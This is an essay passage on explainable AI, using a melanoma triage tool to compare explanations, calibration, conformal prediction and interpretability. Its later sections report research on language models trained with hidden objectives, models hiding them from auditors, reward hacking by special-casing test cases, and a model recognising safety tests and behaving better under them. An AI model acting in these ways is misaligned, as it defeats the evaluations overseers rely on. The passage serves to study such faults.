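Alkhateeb and Solaiman rate counterfactuals highly for both domain experts and lay users, based on their own judgement rather than test results. They also warn that the method can suggest impossible changes, such as a different age, or overlook how inputs depend on each other. For a mole, it might halve the diameter and leave the area unchanged. A patient can't act on a counterfactual about a mole as a rejected borrower might act on one about a loan, but the dermatologist can use it to recheck whether the mole's border is irregular.

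### Similar past cases

Some systems explain an output by showing similar past cases. A network can turn each picture into a list of numbers, and the system finds the past pictures whose lists are closest to the new picture's list. A dermatologist might see five similar lesions with their biopsy results, along with the most similar lesion that turned out to be harmless, and can compare them by eye without knowing anything about the network.

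The cases most similar to the one being explained aren't necessarily the most instructive. In the DARPA programme, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that explains its diagnoses of collapsed lungs with examples chosen to teach the user how the algorithm decides. Turek reports that radiologists in a user study could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition. This suggests they had learned something about how the algorithm behaves, but they would still need to recognise when its answer was wrong.

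### Explanations in a language model's own words

A language model can explain the result of another method in words, turning 0.275 and 0.175 into "mainly the irregular border, and to a lesser extent the size", or it can explain its own answers. When it explains its own answers, it generates the explanation one piece at a time, like any other text, and nothing in this procedure forces it to report the calculation that led to the answer. These explanations therefore need separate testing to check whether they are true.

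The idea predates today's chatbots. Gunning and Aha describe an early proposal to train a second network to generate explanations, much as networks caption pictures, without first identifying the features the original network used.

The table shows what each method might offer the three people in the clinic.

| Method | Engineer | Dermatologist | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | The pen mark raised the probability, so check the training pictures for pen marks | The lower edge mattered most | Retake the picture without the pen mark |
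| SHAP | Average contribution of each input, by camera or clinic | Border 0.275, diameter 0.175 | "Mostly the border", which she can't assess |
| Counterfactual | The point at which a change in the border changes the result | A regular border would have meant no referral | This mole needs a referral |
| Similar cases | The closest training pictures all came from one camera | Similar lesions with biopsy results | Examples of good and bad photographs |
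| Language model | A draft account to check against other methods | "The irregular border suggests melanoma rather than an atypical mole" | "Ask the dermatologist to look before the patient leaves" |

Most of the assistant's column doesn't come from the explanation methods. They provide information about the model, and people who know the job must add the instructions. For example, LIME can show that a pen mark affected the result, but someone at the clinic has to decide that the photograph should then be retaken.

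### Short answers that open into detail

A layered design puts a short answer on the first screen and gives more detail on request. The skin tool might open with "Refer today". One tap could show the irregular border, and another could show the similar cases. The engineer could go further, to the Shapley values and the error rates for that camera. Users don't have to declare themselves experts or novices, and an assistant who wants to learn about borders can open the same details as the dermatologist.

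Alkhateeb and Solaiman propose something similar for posts that social media platforms recommend. Technical users would see LIME's weights as a bar chart, and everyone else would see a plain-language sentence with icons, based on the same output. Of the 106 professionals they surveyed, 50% preferred a simple explanation and 26% needed a detailed one. They have published mock-ups, but as of 2025 they had not built the full system. They also describe RIMA, an existing application that recommends Twitter content and offers explanations at three levels on request, but doesn't adapt them to the type of user.

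A conversational design lets users ask follow-up questions in ordinary words. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) propose a language model that uses other software, such as databases and explanation tools, and turns the results into explanations for data scientists, data analysts or domain experts. The paper's bank of 112 questions covers the data, the training process and the quality of the model as well as individual outputs. Paterakis and colleagues are especially concerned with what happens when engineers hand over a model. The engineers may supply a ranked list of influential inputs, but a road-safety manager wants to know what would happen if she changed something, and whether she can trust the data in all conditions.

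*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) notes that most explanations are still static. When designers do add interaction, earlier reviews found that the most common functions let users request clarification or simulate a change.

Both kinds of design depend on users knowing when to look further. An assistant who sees "patient can go home" has little reason to open the next layer, but if the tool is wrong, the warning may be in that layer. More layers also take more time. One designer whom Liao, Gruen and Miller interviewed found that any added explanation disrupted the smooth workflow that doctors cared about most. The first screen therefore has to include any warning that could change what the user does.

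### The reply to Rudin

Rudin objects that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. Supporters of fitted explanations can reply with Miller's spider example, in which the explanation mentions the legs, deliberately leaves out the eyes and wings, and still answers the question.

This reply works better for some methods than others. LIME's sum is a second model that can misstate what the first one does, so Rudin's objection applies to it fully. The objection mostly doesn't apply to a counterfactual, which makes one claim about one altered case and doesn't imitate the whole model. If Rudin is right, ProPublica's mistake with COMPAS came from fitting a new model to old scores. Investigators who could submit altered cases to COMPAS itself would have had a much better test of whether race affected the score.

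Supporters can add that readable models also need explanations fitted to the user. A doctor using the pneumonia model at a bedside would want to see only the two or three terms that mattered for that patient.

The claim that readable models are less accurate has weaker support. In results from Rudin and Caruana, readable models do about as well as black boxes on tables of meaningful measurements, and DARPA's graph of the supposed trade-off was only notional. One of DARPA's projects also suggests that explanation and accuracy can improve together. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used a technique developed for explanation to check whether an image classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence it had seen in training. Its accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. However, the classifier was still a neural network, and the case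 for keeping black boxes is strongest for photographs.

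## Error bounds in place of reasons

A clinic could also keep its neural network and give nobody an explanation. Supporters of this third view think users mostly need proof of how often the network is wrong, plus a rule for handing over the cases it is likely to get wrong. They doubt that a dermatologist can tell from an explanation whether to believe a particular output.

### The case from medicine

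Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, uses the name "Validation View" for the position that a doctor may use an AI system's output without knowing the reason for it if the system has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and medical devices. Holm argues against this view for some decisions.

Supporters of accepting error bounds in place of reasons point to medicines. Doctors gave patients aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers still aren't sure how lithium steadies mood. Doctors use both because they work, and a trial can show that a drug works even when nobody knows how.

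A convincing theory can do a lot of harm. Surgeons used to perform radical mastectomies on women with breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. The theory was simple and plausible, and it took a series of clinical trials to show that it was false.

Doctors' judgement can be as hard to inspect as a neural network. A dermatologist who has seen thousands of melanomas may recognise one at a glance and struggle to say how. A clinic can at least test the network on a thousand old photographs and count its mistakes.

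Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam applied this argument to medical AI in 2021. According to Holm, they want developers to test each system on as many different populations as possible, and to show that it improves patients' health without serving marginalised groups less well. They consider explanations useful during development, but not a reason to accept an individual output.

One of their reasons is that a heat map shows which part of an image affected the output, but not what about that part mattered. The doctor has to guess, and will probably assume that the network responded to whatever she finds important herself. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that this is mostly a problem with images. If an explanation singles out a patient's blood glucose, a doctor knows what that means. That's a fair point about health records, but it doesn't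 help a clinic whose tool analyzes photographs.

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) adds that people tend to read explanations as claims about causes. A doctor may then reject a good model because its explanation clashes with medical knowledge, or trust a bad one because its explanation fits. The paper argues for basing trust instead on validation and on *impact studies*, which measure whether a model improves the decisions doctors and patients make together.

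Much medical AI research falls well short of this standard. According to Marconi and Cabitza (2025), fewer than 4% of machine-learning studies in high-impact medical informatics journals test the model on outside data, and even fewer measure its uncertainty. Commercial products may have better evidence than the average journal article, but a buyer would have to check.

### Checking and correcting stated confidence

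The engineer can start with the percentages the network already produces and compare them with confirmed diagnoses. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, do this by sorting answers into bins according to their stated confidence. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap, with each bin weighted by how many answers it holds:

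ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. Suppose the skin tool has given 400 answers at two levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 95% | 300 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.0375 |

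The ECE is 0.05 + 0.0375 = 0.0875, so the stated confidence is off by about 9 percentage points on average. For a dermatologist looking at an 80% answer, the stated confidence is off by 20 points. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest also looking at the largest gap in any bin.

The ECE depends on where the engineer draws the bins. If 95 of the 100 answers at 80% had been right, with the other group unchanged, the tool would be underconfident in the 80% group and overconfident in the other, and its ECE would be 0.075. But if a single bin covered both groups, the average confidence and the share right (365 out of 400) would both be 91.25%, so the ECE would be zero. More data wouldn't fix this, and *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) describes binned estimates as biased and inconsistent.

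Narrow bins have the opposite problem. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that the ECE comes out too high when bins hold few answers. If a perfectly calibrated tool gives ten answers at 80% confidence, exactly eight will be right only about 30% of the time, and any other number, higher or lower, counts as error.

Researchers in 2005 found that neural networks were usually well calibrated when choosing between two answers, but the larger networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were not. A 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than an old 5-layer one, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Their explanation is that a network that gets nearly all its training examples right can still improve its training score by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probability estimates got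 worse.

A common repair is *temperature scaling*, which adjusts every probability with a single number, T:

new pₖ = pₖ^(1/T) ÷ (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …)

Each p is the probability the network gives to one label. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 pushes them apart. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, describe the usual way to set T. The engineer takes labelled cases that the network hasn't seen and picks the T that makes their true labels most probable overall.

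If the 400 answers in the table were choices between "melanoma" and "not melanoma", the best T would be about 1.47. It would turn 80% into 72% and 95% into 88%, and cut the ECE from 0.0875 to about 0.044. The 80% answers would still be overconfident, because a single T can't correct two groups that are wrong by different amounts. The engineer would also need new cases to check the result, since she chose T to fit these answers.

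Temperature scaling never changes which label ranks first, so the tool's accuracy stays the same. It can backfire when T is fitted on a small set of cases. If the network gets all of them right, the best-fitting T is as close to zero as possible, which raises the confidence in every answer to 100%. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at 1 or above to prevent this. Temperature scaling also can't change probabilities that have been rounded to 1 or 0. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* describes a model that put exactly 1.00 on one option in about three-quarters of its answers.

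### What a clean test record proves

Some users want an upper bound on an AI tool's error rate, and an engineer can get one by testing the tool on cases with known answers. If the tool's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n.

Suppose an AI system makes no errors in 300 tests. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and if the rate were higher, the chance would be smaller. The engineer can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. The 95% refers to the method, which sets the upper bound too low at most 5% of the time.

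If a system makes no errors in n tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without an error. One error in 300 tests raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

This calculation depends on how the engineer ran the test, not on how the tool works. Three hundred photographs of the same 30 moles aren't independent tests. If she is worried about missed cancers, all 300 cases have to be cancers, and at NICE's rate of 6% she would need about 5,000 referrals to find that many.

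She also can't keep testing new versions of the tool until one passes. If she tests 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 1%, there is about a 63% chance that at least one makes no mistakes on its 300 cases. She would have to test the version that passed on new cases before claiming anything about its error rate.

### Conformal prediction

An upper bound on the overall error rate is the same for every mole, however clear the photograph. *Conformal prediction* gives each mole its own prediction set, a list of possible diagnoses that gets longer when the network's prediction is less certain. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, trace the method to work in the 1990s by Gammerman, Vovk and their research group. They give the example of a patient who may have disease A, B, C or D. An ordinary program would answer "B", while a conformal one might answer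 "B or D", so the doctor knows which two diseases her next test has to distinguish.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain the most common version, *split* conformal prediction. For the skin tool, with a target of at most 10% errors, it would work like this:

1. The engineer sets aside 99 photographs that the network didn't train on and whose diagnoses she knows.
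2. She gives each photograph a score, which is 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct diagnosis. A score near 1 means the network thought the truth unlikely.
3. She sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here α is the error target and n is the number of photographs, so the position is 0.9 × 100 = 90.
4. For each new photograph, the software keeps every label whose score is no higher than that threshold.

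If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the software keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A new photograph might give the following result, where a naevus is an ordinary mole and a keratosis is a rough skin growth.

| Label | Probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Naevus | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Keratosis | 0.10 | 0.90 | No |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |

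The dermatologist sees "melanoma or naevus".

The proof that this works relies only on ranking the scores. The new mole's true diagnosis has a score, although nobody knows it yet. Ranked with the 99 old scores from smallest to largest, it takes one of 100 places. If the new mole comes from the same population as the others, each place is equally likely, so the score has a 90 in 100 chance of landing in the first 90. When it does, it is no higher than the 90th smallest old score, so the software keeps the true diagnosis. The formula uses n + 1 because the new case is ranked too.

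The guarantee assumes that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. The network doesn't have to be calibrated or even accurate. If it produced random numbers, its sets would still contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time, but only by listing nearly every label. Bellotti and Zhao therefore judge a conformal predictor by the size of its sets. Asking for more certainty makes the sets larger, and a 100% guarantee requires listing every label.

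The 90% is an average over many moles and many possible choices of the 99 photographs. With one particular batch, the tool's real coverage could easily be from about 84% to 95%. Hullman and colleagues note that this variation shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many photographs. They also warn that researchers who apply the method occasionally misread the figure as a probability for an individual case. Bellotti and Zhao word their own example that way, describing "B or D" as 95% likely for one named patient.

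### Rules for abstaining

Any of these numbers can be used to decide when the tool should hand a case to a person. One approach is to compare the expected harm of clearing a case with the harm of referring it. If the tool clears a mole that has probability p of being melanoma, the expected harm is p × M, where M is the harm of a missed melanoma. If R is the harm of a referral, the clinic should refer the patient whenever p × M is greater than R, which means whenever p is above R ÷ M. A clinic that considers a missed melanoma 200 times as bad as a needless referral should refer anyone whose risk is above 0.5%. The 200 is a value judgement that no statistical method can supply, and the rule fails if patients the tool rates at 0.5% actually have a 3% risk.

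With the sets above, it would be dangerous to clear every mole whose set doesn't include melanoma, though this rule seems simpler. If the network gave a mole an 85% chance of being a naevus and a 10% chance of being a melanoma, the set would contain only "naevus", and the patient would go home with a one in ten risk of melanoma. The method's guarantee would still hold, because it limits the overall error rate across all diagnoses, and every mistake counts equally towards that rate.

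The engineer can fix this by repeating the ranking with melanomas alone. She collects 99 confirmed melanomas and aims to miss at most 2% of melanomas. The formula now gives position 98, which belongs to the melanoma with the second-lowest probability. If the network gave that one 3%, the clinic refers every mole with a melanoma probability of 3% or more. By the same argument as before, a future melanoma has at least a 98% chance of being referred. However, many more harmless moles will also reach the dermatologist.

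A third kind of rule lets the tool answer only when it is most confident. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) tested this on 917 images of cervical cells labelled normal or abnormal. They trained two small networks and found no significant difference in accuracy between the better one and an average of the two. But the better network made no mistakes in only the most confident 18.3% of its answers, while the average made none in its most confident 72.8%.

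The average was nevertheless worse calibrated than the single network, with an ECE of 0.034 against 0.025, and it missed 14 abnormal cells against 10. So a tool can rank its answers well from safest to riskiest even when its percentages are wrong. The ranking is enough for a rule that passes on the least confident quarter of cases, but the cost rule requires accurate percentages.

Temperature scaling won't improve a poor ranking of cases by confidence. With only two labels, it raises or lowers every confidence without changing their order. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), on software that outlines regions in images, found that temperature scaling did not improve decisions about what to pass to a person, for much the same reason.

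The 72.8%, or about 668 images, needs caution because Albzour and Lam found the cut-off by looking for the first mistake. They therefore can't use the standard calculation, which would normally put the error rate below 0.5% after 668 tests without an error. To get a real bound, they would have to fix the cut-off before testing it on new images. About 74% of their images showed abnormal cells, whereas most smears in a screening programme are normal.

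### What each user receives

The engineer learns how to check the coverage. Bellotti and Zhao recommend testing it in practice even though it has been proven, because the new cases may differ from the old ones and the code may contain mistakes. If she collects 200 new diagnoses, about 180 of the prediction sets should contain the correct diagnosis. A count of 176 is nothing to worry about, but 150 would mean that something has gone wrong. She can repeat the count for each camera and skin colour. Clinics rarely biopsy the moles they clear, so she also has to arrange follow-up for some of those patients to find melanomas the tool missed.

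The dermatologist gets the set of possible diagnoses. If it is "melanoma or naevus", he knows that his examination or biopsy has to distinguish between those two. Hullman and colleagues point out that a set doesn't show which of its members is more likely, so he will probably want the calibrated probabilities as well. Experiments are needed to determine whether doctors decide better with sets than with percentages.

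The assistant gets a short rule. If the screen is red, she fetches the dermatologist before the patient leaves. If it is amber, she retakes the photograph and treats a second amber as red. If it is green, the patient can go home. She doesn't need to know that red means a melanoma probability of at least 3%. Once the clinic has decided how many missed melanomas it can accept, the threshold leads almost directly to an instruction, unlike the output of LIME or SHAP.

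### When the system fails

The main objection is that a bound gives the rate of failure but no guidance on what to do about a failure. If coverage drops from 90% to 78%, the number doesn't show whether the cause is a new camera, a software update or a change in the patients. Cinà and colleagues argue that this makes the comparison with medicines misguided. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the machines can fail in ways that somebody has to control. Unlike a tablet of aspirin, which is the same in every clinic, AI can become unreliable when its input data change, so they think it is more like the X-ray machine.

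They also think developers don't have to choose between testing a system and explaining it. Trials are slow and expensive and often recruit patients unlike the ones doctors see. An explanation could help developers drop an implausible model before anyone spends years on a trial.

The pneumonia model supports their case. Testing its predictions would not have caught the asthma rule, because the pattern in the data was real. The researchers found the fault by reading the model. A trial that sent patients home based on its predictions might also have exposed the fault, but only by putting people with asthma in danger.

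Holm raises a different objection, about decisions that patients share with their doctors. In an example Holm borrows from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system recommends a double mastectomy for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why this treatment should work better than the alternatives, so she can't really weigh the choice. The objection has less force when the tool only selects which moles a dermatologist should look at.

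Supporters of error bounds can reply that a clinic needs a plan for failures, and that the plan can work without reasons. For example, if coverage falls below 85%, the tool could stop clearing patients and a dermatologist could review every photograph until the engineer finds the fault. This would protect patients from the first day, even before anyone understands the problem. Supporters can add that a dermatologist with a heat map isn't much of a safeguard, because he could easily read his own opinion into it.

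The reply works for the dermatologist and the assistant, who only have to stop relying on the tool, but the engineer has to repair it. She can compare error rates by camera and by software version, which may be enough to find a faulty camera. If the cause is something the network learned, like the asthma rule, error rates might never reveal it, and she would have to examine the network itself.

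## Specialists who inspect the model for everyone else

Like most people, the clinic's engineer may not know how to examine a neural network from the inside. Supporters of a fourth view would leave that job to specialists, who would study the network and vouch for it to everyone else.

Patients already rely on experts in this way. They don't study the chemistry of their tablets, because a regulator employs people who can judge the evidence. One team of specialists could find a fault like the asthma rule and protect every clinic that uses the model, including those whose staff would never have noticed the fault. If the specialists discovered that the skin tool responds to pen marks, the company could retrain it, and the assistant wouldn't need a heat map for every mole.

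Amodei (2025) makes the best-known case for this kind of inspection in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. He argues that developers grow AI systems more than they build them, so nobody can predict all of a system's behaviour from its design. Testing from outside may not be enough either, because a deceptive system could give its testers the answers they want. He compares such testing to looking for terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

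Amodei's long-term aim is a "brain scan" that would detect a wide range of faults in a model, much as doctors use an MRI to diagnose a disease and then monitor its treatment. He also expects a better view of a model's internals to help set bounds on its possible errors. Anthropic's goal is to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and Amodei bets that a true "MRI for AI" will exist within 5 to 10 years. He doesn't want governments to mandate such scans yet, because it isn't clear what a law should require of companies.

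### Activations, features and circuits

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Specialists in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what these numbers represent and how the network uses them. A *feature* is a part of the activations that represents something a person can name.

In early work on image networks, researchers found single numbers, or *neurons*, with a clear meaning. Amodei describes a car detector that responded when wheel detectors were active below the car. In language models, most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated concepts because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, which is called *superposition*.

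Suppose one layer of the skin tool has three neurons, and the network uses them to store four features.

| Feature | Pattern across the three neurons |
|---|---|
| Irregular border | (1, 0, 1) |
| Pen mark | (0, 1, 1) |
| Hair | (1, 1, 0) |
| Ruler in the picture | (1, 1, 1) |

A photograph produces the activations (2, 1, 3). The third neuron responds to borders, pen marks and rulers, so its value of 3 alone doesn't show which of these is in the photograph. But the whole list equals 2 × "irregular border" plus 1 × "pen mark", and no other pair of patterns adds up to it.

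In a real network, nobody knows the patterns in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns them by trying to rebuild the activations from as few patterns as possible. Its training minimises

‖h − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Here h is the list of activations, each d is a pattern, and each f is the non-negative strength of that pattern. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second pushes most of the strengths to zero, and λ sets how strongly. People, or another AI model, then name each pattern by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

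A *circuit* is a group of features that act on one another in steps. When a user asks Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

A network can represent something without using it, so researchers also need *causal interventions*, in which they change a feature and observe how the output changes. For the photograph above, a specialist could subtract the pen mark, which changes the activations to (2, 0, 2), and run the remaining layers again. If the melanoma probability fell from 80% to 30%, the network was relying heavily on the pen mark. If it stayed at 80%, the network had detected the mark but did not use it. In one intervention, Anthropic strengthened a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature until the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

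### Searching for planted faults

An *auditing game* tests whether such tools help people find faults. One team secretly trains a fault into a model, and other teams try to discover it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game with a language model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools.

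That was encouraging, but four teams and one model were too few to tell how much the tools contributed, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which they could run thousands of times. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

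The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat alone. The most useful tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second AI model to write many varied pieces of text for the suspect model to continue, without looking inside the suspect model. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall. Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models with the strongest training against confessing.

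The agent sometimes had the right evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A human specialist might have followed the clue. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model might also have done better.

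*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools on simpler faults. The researchers trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules, each based on one to four of ten labelled inputs. An AI examiner saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the rest. Some models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some gave a false explanation, and some had not been trained to explain it.

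| Evidence besides the ten decisions | Truthful models | Untrained in explaining | Misleading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

*Relevance patching* estimates how strongly each input affects the decision. It was the best of the internal tools, and it kept its advantage when the models gave false explanations. That supports Amodei's argument for looking inside models, though the gain was modest. With rules that used four inputs, which are hardly more complicated than the skin scorecard, every method scored between 57% and 61%.

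In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at recognising harmful requests than a simple formula fitted directly to the model's activations. The team cut back its work on the autoencoders.

### Turning activations into words

Sparse autoencoders and circuit diagrams are also hard to read because their outputs are still complex, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out. Several newer tools translate activations into ordinary language, which might let people without specialist training inspect a model. An *activation oracle*, for example, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

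Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models. One writes a description of the activations, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both for a close match, which the researchers measure as

1 − (average rebuilding error ÷ average error from always guessing the mean activations)

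A score of 0 means the description is no help, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user was a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected bad training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. They couldn't have identified this cause from an error rate alone.

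The descriptions also contain false statements. One description of a text about Korean history named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. They advise reading for themes and checking important findings by another method. The clinic assistant could read such a description as easily as a specialist, but she wouldn't know which parts to ignore.

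Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, produce a ranked list of words instead. Their *Jacobian lens* measures how a small change in the activations would affect what the model writes, now or later, and averages this effect over 1,000 texts. The result is a table of numbers, J, for each layer. To read a new set of activations, h, the researchers calculate

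word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the table the model normally uses to turn its last layer into words, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" converts them into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are the ones the activations most dispose the model to produce.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. For a model trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests it included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. Removing those representations sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that the test had missed. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on error rates alone, because a model that behaves better during tests will have a misleadingly low one.

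The lens works only for concepts that the model can write as a single unit of text, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. A list of words also leaves a lot to interpretation. For example, the word "trick" could mean that the model is planning a trick or that it has noticed one.

### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults may be unusually easy to find. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to keep the user's gender secret. The model replies that it has no information about the user's gender, but its activations show strong signals for "female". A specialist can spot the secret because nothing in the conversation accounts for these signals.

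Faults that arise in ordinary training don't always stand out like this. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of unexpected behaviours from language models and looked for their causes by editing the prompts. Google's Gemma model, for instance, misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30.

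The four researchers then asked an AI examiner to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. The examiner did no better with a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder than by reading the conversation. All four had helped develop activation oracles, so they had little reason to want this result.

The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions included this causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference. A specialist inspecting the pneumonia model might see "asthma" and "low risk" in a description without learning that one had led to the other.

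Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs these tools when they can edit the prompt and run the model again. The tools would be most valuable for questions this can't settle, such as whether a model recognised a test without saying so. But they failed on questions with known answers, which makes them harder to trust when the answer is unknown.

### From a mechanism to an error bound

Knowing how a network works can also help prove how often it is right. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) demonstrated this on tiny networks trained to pick the largest number from a short list.

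Suppose the list has four numbers, each from 0 to 63. The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list and count the correct answers. This requires no understanding of the network, but it means checking 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. With ten numbers, there would be more than a billion billion lists.

Now suppose a specialist discovers that the network gives the most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. The main risk is that another large number gets too much weight. In a simplified version of the proof, she checks each pairing of a largest number with another number, at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairings, and assumes the worst possible values for the other two numbers. If the pairings that pass this check cover 90% of all lists, the network must be right at least 90% of the time. Its real accuracy may be higher, because the other two numbers rarely have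 those worst values.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program uses the network's weights and the specialist's explanation to calculate a worst-case limit on performance. A better explanation gives a tighter limit or a shorter calculation. A poor explanation should produce a weak limit rather than a false one, so users wouldn't have to trust the specialist's account of how the network works. Anyone with the weights could rerun the program.

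No explanation covers everything a network does, and the proof has to assume the worst about the rest. Suppose the correct answer leads by 0.5, and ten unexplained effects each add or subtract 0.1. If a coin toss decided the direction of each effect, the correct answer would still win about 95% of the time. But in the worst case all ten subtract, for a total loss of 1.0, so the proof can't count any of these cases as correct. Gross and colleagues found that such errors build up and are a key obstacle. They suggest that future work might use typical cases instead, which would give up the strict guarantee.

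Researchers published further work on compact proofs in 2024 and 2025, but the proofs still seem to be limited to small networks that do mathematical tasks. The skin tool's size is a problem, and a proof also needs an exact definition of the right answer for every input, which nobody can write for melanoma. The clinic would still have to test the tool on moles with biopsy results.

### Trusting the inspectors

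If specialists can't prove that a model is safe, everyone else has to trust their judgement. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda disagrees with Amodei about how reliable that judgement can become. Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. He doesn't expect current research to produce highly reliable safety checks for superintelligent systems, whether by interpretability or any other method. He still considers interpretability useful and worth funding. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

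An unreliable inspection can find faults, but when it finds none, that is only weak evidence that the model has none. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models have a serious fault, and inspectors find 58% of the faults without raising any false alarms. They would clear 942 models, and 42 of those, or 4.5%, would be faulty. The 58% is the agent's best overall result in AuditBench. On the hardest group of models, its average success rate was 22.2%, which would leave a fault in about 8% of the cleared models, compared with 10% of all models before inspection.

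The comparison with medicines also has limits. Supporters of error bounds use it too, and it fits their view at least as well because regulators judge drugs largely by trials. Drug regulators don't work for the manufacturer, whereas Anthropic's own researchers inspected Claude Opus 4.6. Those researchers have good reason to find faults before customers do, but their employer has a product to sell.

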